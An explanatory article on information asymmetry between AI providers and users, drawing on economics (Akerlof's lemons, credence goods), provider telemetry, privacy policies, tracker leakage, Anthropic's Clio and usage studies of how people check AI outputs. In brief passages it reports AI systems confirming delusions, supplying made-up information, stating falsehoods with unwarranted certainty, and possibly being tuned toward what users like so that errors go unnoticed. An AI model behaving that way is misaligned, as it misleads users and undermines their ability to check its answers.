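# Information asymmetry between AI providers and users, and what it does to users' ability to check AI outputs

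## What is the information gap between AI providers and users?

Information asymmetry exists when one party knows relevant facts that the other does not, as with doctors and patients or car dealers and buyers. It also exists between the companies that run AI systems and the people who rely on their answers. The company sees a very large number of exchanges and can change the system at any time, while each user sees only their own exchanges. This matters for safety because companies leave much of the checking to users. Many AI products carry a notice that answers may be wrong and that important ones need verifying.

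Suppose a woman about to rent a shop pastes the thirty-page lease into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot returns a clear one-page summary that covers the rent, deposit and repairs, but it leaves out a clause that renews the lease for three years unless she gives notice six months before the end.

A user who asks an AI to summarize her lease can judge the result only from the lease, the summary and her memory of earlier exchanges. The company providing the AI can know which model wrote the summary, what instructions its software added before her request, and whether its engineers changed either last week. It can also know how the model scored on internal tests with long documents, which sorts of clause it tends to omit, how many other people asked for a contract summary that day, and how many of them asked again or complained. But this information is mostly about rates across many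 cases, so the company doesn't know whether her summary is right unless someone checks it.

A provider is the company that runs an AI system and serves its answers to others. A user is a person who gives the system a task and relies on what it returns. Telemetry is data that a product records automatically about its use, such as clicks, edits, approvals and session length. Usage data is telemetry plus the conversations and the ratings users give. User oversight is whatever users do to notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system produces. The shop tenant exercises it if she opens the lease to look for a notice period or, with less effort, types "does this renew automatically?"

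### Three gaps

The tenant lacks information about the quality of the answer, the system that produced it, and how users behave as a group.

The answer gap, the one most obvious to the user, is that she does not know whether the summary of her lease is accurate and complete. She can close it by reading the lease carefully, if she has enough legal knowledge, but then the summary has saved her no work. The provider has a statistical advantage because it can measure the error rate, the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong, by having lawyers check a sample. If she knew that one in twelve lease summaries omitted an important clause (an invented figure), she could decide sensibly how much of the lease to read.

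The shop tenant cannot close the system gap by reading the lease. Which model answered, what its developers tested and what they found are facts about the provider's business, and she learns them only if the provider publishes them. Policymakers have far more leverage than she does, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they too have limited access to information about how companies test, evaluate and monitor their systems. The report also finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

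The population gap is easier to overlook. The user sees only her own conversation, so she cannot tell whether people in her position usually check their summaries. She might reasonably think that if these summaries often dropped clauses, somebody would have noticed by now. The provider can at least estimate from usage data whether anybody does notice, but she has no way to find out.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A property lawyer who knows leases well can quickly judge the summary without knowing which model wrote it.

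### Businesses in the middle

A business that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a property website with a lease-reading tool, can check the model's answers better than an individual tenant can. It may have logs of its customers' documents, the answers they received and the complaints that followed. With a few thousand leases and a lawyer on staff, it can measure the error rate for that specific task. The business is itself a provider to its customers, but it still lacks most of what the model's provider knows about the system.

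*Information Flow* (2024), a chapter of the AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes information gaps all along the chain from a model's developers, through the "deployers" who put it to use, to the people at the end. For instance, an employer who buys a hiring tool may need to know whether the training data resemble the employer's own pool of applicants.

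A business can keep logs of an AI tool's output without knowing how good that output is. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a service that lets people text a US city's emergency number in 55 languages. The call centre buys its software from a vendor, which advertises that it uses Microsoft Azure for language detection and translation. When Court and Downing visited in September 2025, staff told them that Microsoft gave no access to the underlying model or its training data. The vendor had supplied no evaluation data either, and nobody was running an ongoing evaluation of the tool, so the centre had the messages but no measure of translation quality. Dispatchers see both the original message and the translation, but they usually cannot read the original. The texter is the only one able to spot a wrong translation, but sees neither the translation nor the name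 of the detected language, and is not told that a machine is translating.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of what such a gap does to a market, using second-hand cars as a simple case ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners know how good their cars are because they have driven them. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so all the cars sell at the same price.

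In Akerlof's worked example, information asymmetry prevents every sale, even though each would leave both sides better off. Car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth no more than p to them, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p and average p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market. At a price of 1, the average car on offer is worth 0.75 to a buyer, but if the price falls to 0.75, the average car is worth only about 0.56.

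The asymmetry causes the problem, not uncertainty itself. In the same example, trade resumes if both sides know the quality of every car or if both are equally unsure of it. When both are unsure, owners know nothing that buyers don't, so they have no reason to hold back the better cars.

AI services fit this story only in part, because a provider with an unusually reliable model does not withdraw it from sale. But Akerlof begins with a more general point that does apply, which is that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, and little to the one who supplied it. If tenants judge "AI summaries" by their general reputation, a provider that spends money to halve the number of clauses its summaries omit gains little from it.

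Akerlof also lists institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name works because a disappointed buyer can retaliate by not buying again, but the buyer first has to discover that the product was bad. Someone who buys a bad used car usually finds out when it breaks down, while someone who gets a bad answer from an AI system may not find out. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lemons set-up to a simulated market of AI systems, notes that users often cannot verify quality either before or after use.

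### Search, experience and credence goods

In the early 1970s, economists developed a classification of product qualities based on when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before they buy it, but they can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. Their main control over experience qualities is deciding whether to buy the brand again.

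*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using them. Its typical example was the repair shop. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains that the customer can tell afterwards that the car runs but not whether it needed all the work done, and that the firm that diagnoses the fault also profits from the repair. *Contesting fake news* (2025) describes a broader variety, "label credence goods", in which some attribute of the product stays undetected even after consumption. AI answers are closer to this variety. The tenant knows she needs a complete summary but cannot tell whether she got one.

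When applying these classes to AI, it helps to consider the moment a user relies on an answer instead of the moment they buy the service, since a subscriber pays once a month and receives hundreds of answers.

A short program that sorts a spreadsheet has mostly search qualities, because the user can run it on a copy of the file and check the result before relying on it. A recipe has experience qualities, because the user finds out whether it is good by cooking and eating the dish. A legal or medical opinion is largely a credence good. The tenant may happen to give notice in good time for unrelated reasons, move out after two years, and never learn that the summary was defective. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice to wait and then recovers does not know whether the advice was sound or whether she was lucky.

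The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the examples suggest. Nelson wrote about qualities rather than whole goods, and a single AI answer usually has qualities of every kind. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out that a program may fail only in edge cases. The user who ran it on one spreadsheet has tested the ordinary case and is taking the rest on trust. They add that a user may discover a mistake only after making the decision that depended on it.

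The class of good also depends on who is asking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer who can perform the diagnosis herself may have no credence-good problem. A property lawyer can check the lease summary much as Nelson's shopper inspects the dress. The share of AI output that works as a credence good therefore grows when people ask AI questions they could not have answered themselves, and being able to ask such questions is a large part of AI's appeal.

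Some evidence from older markets suggests that sellers respond to how much the buyer seems to know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. This is weak evidence, because doctors' families may also differ from other people in health and habits. Chiu and Karni cite clearer evidence from a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who appeared not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. The experiment shows that sellers can exploit an information gap when they can tell that the buyer is ignorant and gain from it, but it isn't evidence that any AI provider does so.

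Quality can suffer even if no provider cheats. Zhang and colleagues model two competing providers, one of which offers a more reliable but slower system. Here v is the value of the extra reliability to a user, ℓ is the nuisance of the delay, and λ is the share of users who can interpret evidence about reliability. All users notice the delay, but only that share notices the reliability, so the market perceives the better system's advantage as λv − ℓ. If v is 10, ℓ is 3 and λ is one fifth, the perceived advantage is −1, so a system that is actually better by 7 looks slightly worse, even before users consider its higher price. These numbers are only an illustration, and the model rests on assumptions rather than market data, but it identifies the share of users who can recognise reliability as the quantity to watch.

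### What users know and providers do not

Users also have information that providers lack. NTIA notes that developers may not know the contexts in which people use their systems, and may therefore make inaccurate claims about those systems or fail to communicate their limits. The tenant knows why she wants the summary. If she plans to sell the business in two years, the renewal clause is the most important line in the document, but the pasted text doesn't show that. She also knows, or will eventually learn, what happened after she received the summary.

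The emergency texting service shows how useful this local knowledge can be. Downing's colleagues, who work with refugees, tried the tool in their own languages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but the Bhutanese-Nepali community, which makes up most of the area's Nepali speakers, texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. One colleague was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The tool was also built to handle only formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. According to Court and colleagues, the service's intended users could have pointed out both problems on the first day.

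For search and experience qualities, a provider can largely make up for this by collecting more usage data, because users who find that a program crashes will usually complain or try again, and the logs record it. More usage data doesn't help in the same way with credence qualities, because it only captures problems that users notice. A tenant who does not notice the missing clause thanks the chatbot and closes the window, and her session looks the same in the logs as a successful one. To learn about the errors users miss, a provider has to pay for expert review or follow up on what happened later, however many logs it has.

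AI also affects information gaps other than the one between provider and user. United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, a September 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, returns to the used-car example and notes that software can now compare service histories, insurance records and sensor readings that an ordinary buyer would never have pieced together. Similarly, even an imperfect summary may leave the tenant better informed in dealing with her landlord than thirty unread pages would, though by relying on it she accepts an information gap between herself and the AI provider.

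Whether a provider's greater knowledge weakens users' ability to check outputs is an open question. A tenant can still read her lease as well as before, however much the provider learns. If the provider finds out which clauses its model drops, it can fix the fault or warn her, which makes her safer. But the provider might also adjust its system towards what users notice and like, so that the remaining errors are the ones they don't see. Or the answers might be right so often that users stop checking. Answering the question requires measuring whether the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer notices, falls as providers learn more, and whether the error rate falls fast enough to make up for it.

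## What do providers record, and what does it let them know?

To learn how users handle its AI's answers, a provider needs some record of what they did after reading them. An AI product can log several kinds of user actions besides the conversation, though most of them have more than one possible explanation.

| Stream | What the software can log | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | The request, the pasted document, the answer and any follow-up questions | Whether the answer was right |
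| Ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user checked the answer before rating it |
| Regenerated answers | A request for another attempt at the same question | Whether the first answer was wrong or merely dull |
| Edits | What the user changed in a draft or a piece of code | Whether she corrected a mistake or preferred another wording |
| Approvals | Whether the user let an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks itself, such as changing files) go ahead, and how quickly | Whether she read the request first |
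| Interruptions | The moment at which the user stopped the system | Whether she spotted an error or changed her mind |
| Session length | How long the window stayed open and how many messages passed | Whether she was reading or making coffee |

The product determines which of these signals exist. Users of a plain chatbot have nothing to approve, and once the tenant copies her lease summary into an email, the chatbot's software cannot track the edits she makes there.

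The provider can also connect the signals to an account. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's consumer users by its own staff and outside economists, started with a count of the messages each user sent each day. It also used each user's date of first use, country of registration, subscription plan and, for those who had given their age, an age band. Users can download part of what the company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected such downloads from 300 volunteers and found profile details, time-stamped conversations, the model used, uploaded files and a list of the answers each person had rated.

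Providers can also run randomised comparisons, as software companies routinely do. They randomly assign users to version A or version B of the product and compare how often each group regenerates an answer, gives a thumbs-down or leaves. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because the users and their questions change too. Chatterji's team estimated that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and a shift that large could change the rate of complaints even if the model stayed the same. The tenant can't run either comparison properly, since she has one account and usually doesn't know which version she is using.

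### What the policies allow

The user's plan largely determines whether a company may train its models on this material. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, data sharing for training is on by default, and switching it off protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists prompts, answers, images and files among the content the company may use, depending on the user's settings, so the tenant's thirty-page lease could become training material.

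Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) unless the customer opts in. An API customer can opt in by, for example, giving feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out models.

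People at AI companies can still read conversations after a user switches off training. *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, a Tom's Guide article for consumers on the policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, reports that all four let staff or contractors review some conversations for purposes that include investigating abuse, identifying mistakes and improving the models. Microsoft offers no complete opt-out from this review because it reviews suspected violations of its rules. Anthropic removes account details from conversations before staff review them for model improvement, but it makes an exception to users' privacy choices for conversations that its safety systems flag.

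The companies also differ in how long they keep chats. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details from them or must keep them for legal or security reasons. Anthropic generally keeps Claude's "incognito" chats for 30 days. Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned activity history off, and it can keep human-reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. A paid consumer subscription does not by itself give users more privacy at any of these companies. Business contracts often do, but their terms vary.

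A human reviewer might notice the clause missing from the tenant's summary. But Google disconnects conversations from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the tenant's privacy, and it also means the reviewer would not know whom to warn.

### Data that reaches other companies

Some of what users type also goes to companies they have never dealt with. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues examined the web versions of 42 chatbots, 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They opened accounts, entered prepared prompts, recorded all outgoing traffic and searched it for the prompts and the titles the sites gave the conversations. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, scripts that a site embeds to measure its visitors or its advertising, and nine sent the user's exact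 words.

Most of this leakage comes from reusing tools designed for ordinary websites. A tracker on a shop's site reads the page title, which might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbots give each conversation its own page and a title that summarises the request, so the same tracker might collect "Early exit from shop lease". You.com put the prompt itself in the page's web address, so any tracker that read the address received the prompt. On two other sites, a session-replay tool, which reconstructs what a visitor saw and did, read the prompt from the text box.

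Companies that received chat titles or prompts through trackers could often tell which user they came from. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked a title or prompt, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both. Bekos and colleagues tested free accounts from one location in the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so people elsewhere or with stricter settings may face less tracking. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study. The researchers measured what data left the browser but could not observe how the recipients used it.

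Two other studies found similar leaks. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, tested nine AI services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found that all but Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted third parties. It also observed analytics data going to ChatGPT's own domain, so a user who blocks every outside tracker may still be sending telemetry to the provider.

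All this widens the information gap without adding a check on the quality of AI outputs. An advertising company may learn that the tenant is worried about her lease, but it has no reason to find out whether the AI's summary of it was complete.

### How Clio works

A provider with millions of conversations still has to work out what is in them. Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to find patterns in conversations without having people read the raw text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). It works in five steps.

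1. **Extract facets.** For each conversation, Clio collects a few attributes, or "facets". Ordinary code counts the number of turns, and a language model answers questions such as what task the user wanted done. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each short description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts these points into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
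3. **Describe.** A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. **Filter.** Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. **Organise.** Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy and a map, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" down to much narrower tasks.

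This process would record the tenant's conversation as something like "summarise a commercial lease", with two turns, and put it in a cluster of contract summaries. An analyst could see how large the cluster was, whether it was growing and, if the company had added a facet for complaints, how many of those users complained. The missing clause would not appear unless the company had also added a facet in which a model compared each summary with its lease.

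To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio placed 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not the quality of the answers in them. Conversations that a model writes to fit a category also probably stick to one subject more than real ones do. The privacy figure comes from the company's own tests, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

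Clio lets a company see patterns that no single conversation reveals. One cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. The company also used Clio to look for faults in its own safety filters. For each cluster, researchers compared how often the filters flagged conversations with how worrying another model judged them to be. Where the two differed, they found the filters wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Someone whose CV had triggered the filter could not have known that other applicants' CVs were triggering it too.

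Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that Clio's research runs give employees no access to raw conversations, but a small number of authorised staff can trace results from a separate safety version to individual accounts. The safety version also skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check.

Other providers now use related methods. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's Urania system, which clusters and summarises conversations about image generation under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Tamkin's team had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's detailed text summaries and relied on layers of filtering instead. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft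 study of Bing Copilot conversations over time, used the outputs of automatic classifiers and reported only aggregates of more than 200 users. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), also from Microsoft, a model read all of a user's conversations and wrote a short profile of that person, which then helped it classify each conversation. The study used the profiles only for classification, but they show how much a provider could infer about one user if it chose to.

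### What OpenAI could and could not measure

Chatterji and colleagues used models to classify messages from a larger population, without any researcher reading the messages. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages a week. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and a model then assigned the message to predefined categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

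About 77% of the conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. In roughly two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

The researchers also estimated user satisfaction with a classifier, which labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

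The measure behind this apparently steady improvement is very noisy. To test their classifiers, the researchers had staff label 149 messages from a public collection and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.83 against the majority human label on whether a message was about work, but only 0.14 on satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27). The humans agreed with one another only slightly better on satisfaction, at 0.20. They did not see ChatGPT's answers, because answers tend to be long and can take an expert to judge. Even with a perfect score, the measure would therefore show how users reacted, not whether the answers were right.

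Explicit ratings also have problems. Of the ratings users gave, 86% were thumbs-up. When users gave a thumbs-down, the classifier was about equally likely to call the exchange good or bad, so it missed much of the dissatisfaction they had expressed.

The results by topic fit the distinction between qualities users can judge and those they can't. The ratio of good to bad exchanges was lowest for images and other media, at 1.7, followed by technical help at 2.7. It was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk and role play. A user can see at once that a picture has the wrong number of people in it, or that a program won't run. The models may also have been worse at pictures and programs, and the ratio can't separate the two explanations. This seriously limits the use of satisfaction as a stand-in for accuracy, and the limitation matters more if companies train models on the same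 reactions.

OpenAI now regularly updates its usage figures under the name Signals. The October 2026 update of *Signals individual data* covers sampled messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on individual plans. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people are using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Outside researchers depend on volunteers for comparable data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's study, used complete chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Such histories give more detail about each person than OpenAI's published aggregates, but they cover only people willing to share them.

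### What scale makes visible

Suppose that a serious harm occurs in one conversation out of 1,300, and that a user has 300 conversations a year, each with the same independent risk. Her chance of meeting the harm at least once in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

Most users would therefore see nothing wrong all year. A user would need about 13 years of such use to have a 95% chance of encountering the harm at least once, and could learn little from a single case about how common it is. A provider with 1.5 million conversations would have about 1,150 cases, enough to investigate whether the harm is concentrated in particular topics, languages or versions of the model.

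Changes over time are even harder for a user to detect. Say that an update raises the error rate from 5% to 7%. A standard formula gives the number of outputs, n, that someone would have to check both before and after the update:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.07. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. The formula gives a sample size of about 2,200 outputs from before the update and 2,200 from after it.

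A user who received one checkable answer in each of her 300 conversations a year would need more than seven years on either side of the update to collect 2,200 answers for each period, and would have to check every one fully. The provider would have replaced the model many times by then. By Chatterji and colleagues' figures, ChatGPT's consumer users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or about 30,000 a second, so OpenAI could collect 2,200 answers in less than a tenth of a second.

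Checking the outputs takes much longer. If an expert needs ten minutes for each answer (an invented figure), comparing all 4,400 outputs takes more than 700 hours of work. A large company can do that for the tasks it considers important, but probably not for every task and every update.

Counting clicks takes far less work because nobody has to read the answers. By the same formula, a provider needs about 31,000 answers per version to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5% in the share of answers that users regenerate.

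### What providers still cannot see

Providers know least about what happens outside the chat. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, which analyses conversations, cannot observe what people do with the answers. Advertising may give companies a partial view of what happens next. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, can now receive information from advertisers about what people bought. A purchase shows that someone acted, perhaps on the chatbot's advice, but it is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

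Providers also depend on labels that models assign, and even small error rates in those labels can greatly distort counts of rare events. A classifier for the harm that occurs in one of 1,300 conversations might catch 99% of real cases and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless conversations. Out of 1.5 million conversations, it would flag about 1,140 real cases and about 15,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. The raw count would make the harm look fourteen times as common as it is. A provider can correct for this by having people read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, but that brings back the cost of human review and the privacy problem.

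Clustering has the opposite weakness with rare events, because it discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* gives fifty conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a run of 100,000 conversations, the same harm would occur about 77 times. If those cases formed two equal clusters, both would fall below fifty and be dropped from the results. Analysts can search directly for a harm they already know about, but Clio's main attraction was its ability to find problems nobody had thought of.

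The conversations a provider studies may also differ from those it leaves out. OpenAI's study excluded business and education plans, people who opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, and deleted conversations. Anthropic's published Clio results excluded business customers and the API, although its safety staff ran the tool on some API traffic.

These gaps can give a misleading impression of how people use AI. In the OpenAI data, technical help fell from 12% of usage to about 5% in a year. Chatterji's team suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools that reach the models through the API, which the sample excludes. Someone who looked only at consumer chats might have concluded that people were losing interest in AI for programming. It is also unknown whether careful users are more likely to opt out. If they are, the provider would underestimate how much people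 check AI outputs.

Privacy limits cause some of these blind spots, and they also protect users. Having lawyers check summaries against real leases means letting strangers read tenants' private documents. A provider could instead test the model on leases that it buys or writes. But those may be cleaner than the leases users submit, which might be bad scans with missing pages and the landlord's handwritten changes.

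## What does usage data reveal about how people check AI outputs?

Usage data rarely reveals what share of errors users catch, because it doesn't show how many errors the answers contained. It does show signs of checking, such as a user asking a chatbot to explain its reasoning or stopping an agent halfway through a task. In January and February 2026, Anthropic published three studies of these signs, covering everyday chats, conversations in which people rely on Claude's judgement, and coding.

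### Signs of checking in a chat

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from a list of 24 behaviours that Anthropic developed with professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller to describe safe and effective work with AI. Only 11 are visible in a chat, and three of these amount to checking: noticing missing context, checking facts, and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The other 13, such as being honest with colleagues about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of them are among the most consequential.

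The sample was 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week on Claude.ai. A Claude model labelled each behaviour as present or absent in each conversation.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other behaviours from the list, compared with 1.33 in the rest, and were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation for this reason, but building on answers may not cause the other behaviours. A user who spots a mistake has a reason to continue, and a longer conversation gives more opportunities for every behaviour.

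About one in eight conversations (1,209) produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a finished item such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave Claude more direction in these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

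These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two shares is √(p(1 − p)/1,209 + p(1 − p)/8,621), which is largest when p is one half. Even then, the margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is 3.0 points, and all three gaps are larger. Artifact conversations probably weren't too short for checking either, since users were 9.7 points more likely to refine their work in them.

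### Polish, or checking somewhere else?

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. Alternatively, it suggests, artifacts may involve tasks where facts matter less than appearance, such as designing a web page, or users may check them outside the chat. If the shop tenant asks for a letter giving notice to her landlord, she might show it to a friend before sending it, and the log would not include that check.

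If outside checks explain the gap, it should be largest for code and apps, which users can run, and small for letters and reports, which users can't test quickly. If polish lowers scrutiny, the gap should persist for letters and reports. Anthropic's published comparison can't separate the two explanations because it groups all artifacts together.

There is better evidence for code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to log them publicly, and linked each session to the code the developer committed (saved to the project's history). Only 59% of the code that agents wrote was committed, mostly because developers decided not to keep the rest. Developers can discard code in their own files without telling the agent, so a chat log would understate how much they reject.

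Some of the same data suggests that developers check less when the agent writes nearly all the code. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where the developer and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have done better work or the user may have checked it less. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded work, 0.15 in the shared work and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone.

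The projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that inattention caused the extra vulnerabilities. But it fits the idea that people check a program by running it, which reveals crashes but not security holes. So outside checks do happen, at least for code, and probably explain part of the gap in the Fluency Index. They seem to cover mainly the qualities that are easy to test. There is often no equivalent test for a polished report or a lease summary, and for those the worry about polish remains plausible but unproven.

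Users often don't object when a chatbot gives a bad answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 79% of the cases where the AI failed, the user gave no open sign of a problem. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines one recurring pattern, the "confidence trap", as the AI stating something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepting it.

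Some people will have noticed a failure and left without comment, so the 79% is not the share of errors that users missed. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original 2024-era answers with answers from three newer models. Failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible by their definition. No user saw the replacement answers, so this result is a projection.

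### When users hand over the judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often Claude might take over a user's own judgement, a more serious problem than an unchecked fact. They used Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or what she did next. The researchers therefore rated each conversation's potential to have these effects, from none to severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates alongside the paper:

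| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude, across several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

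The tenant could run into any of them in a dispute with her landlord. Claude might assure her that his slow replies are part of a plan to evict her. It might tell her whether she is a bad person for withholding rent. Or she might paste in each of his emails and send back whatever reply Claude writes.

A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical help, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

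Severe reality distortion is so rare that a few false flags can substantially inflate its reported rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,600, half of the reported severe cases would be false. The screening step lowers the reported rates, because in tests it lost a little over a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

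The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even with a good deal of such error. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type (the chart on Anthropic's website shows about 9.5%). The figure was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of usage. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate for someone who mainly asks Claude about her marriage.

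The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely. At the severe level, user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, emotional attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily functioning in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Part of that link may come from how the two were measured, because the same model rated both from the same transcript, and a user who says she can't function without Claude is probably also leaving decisions to it.

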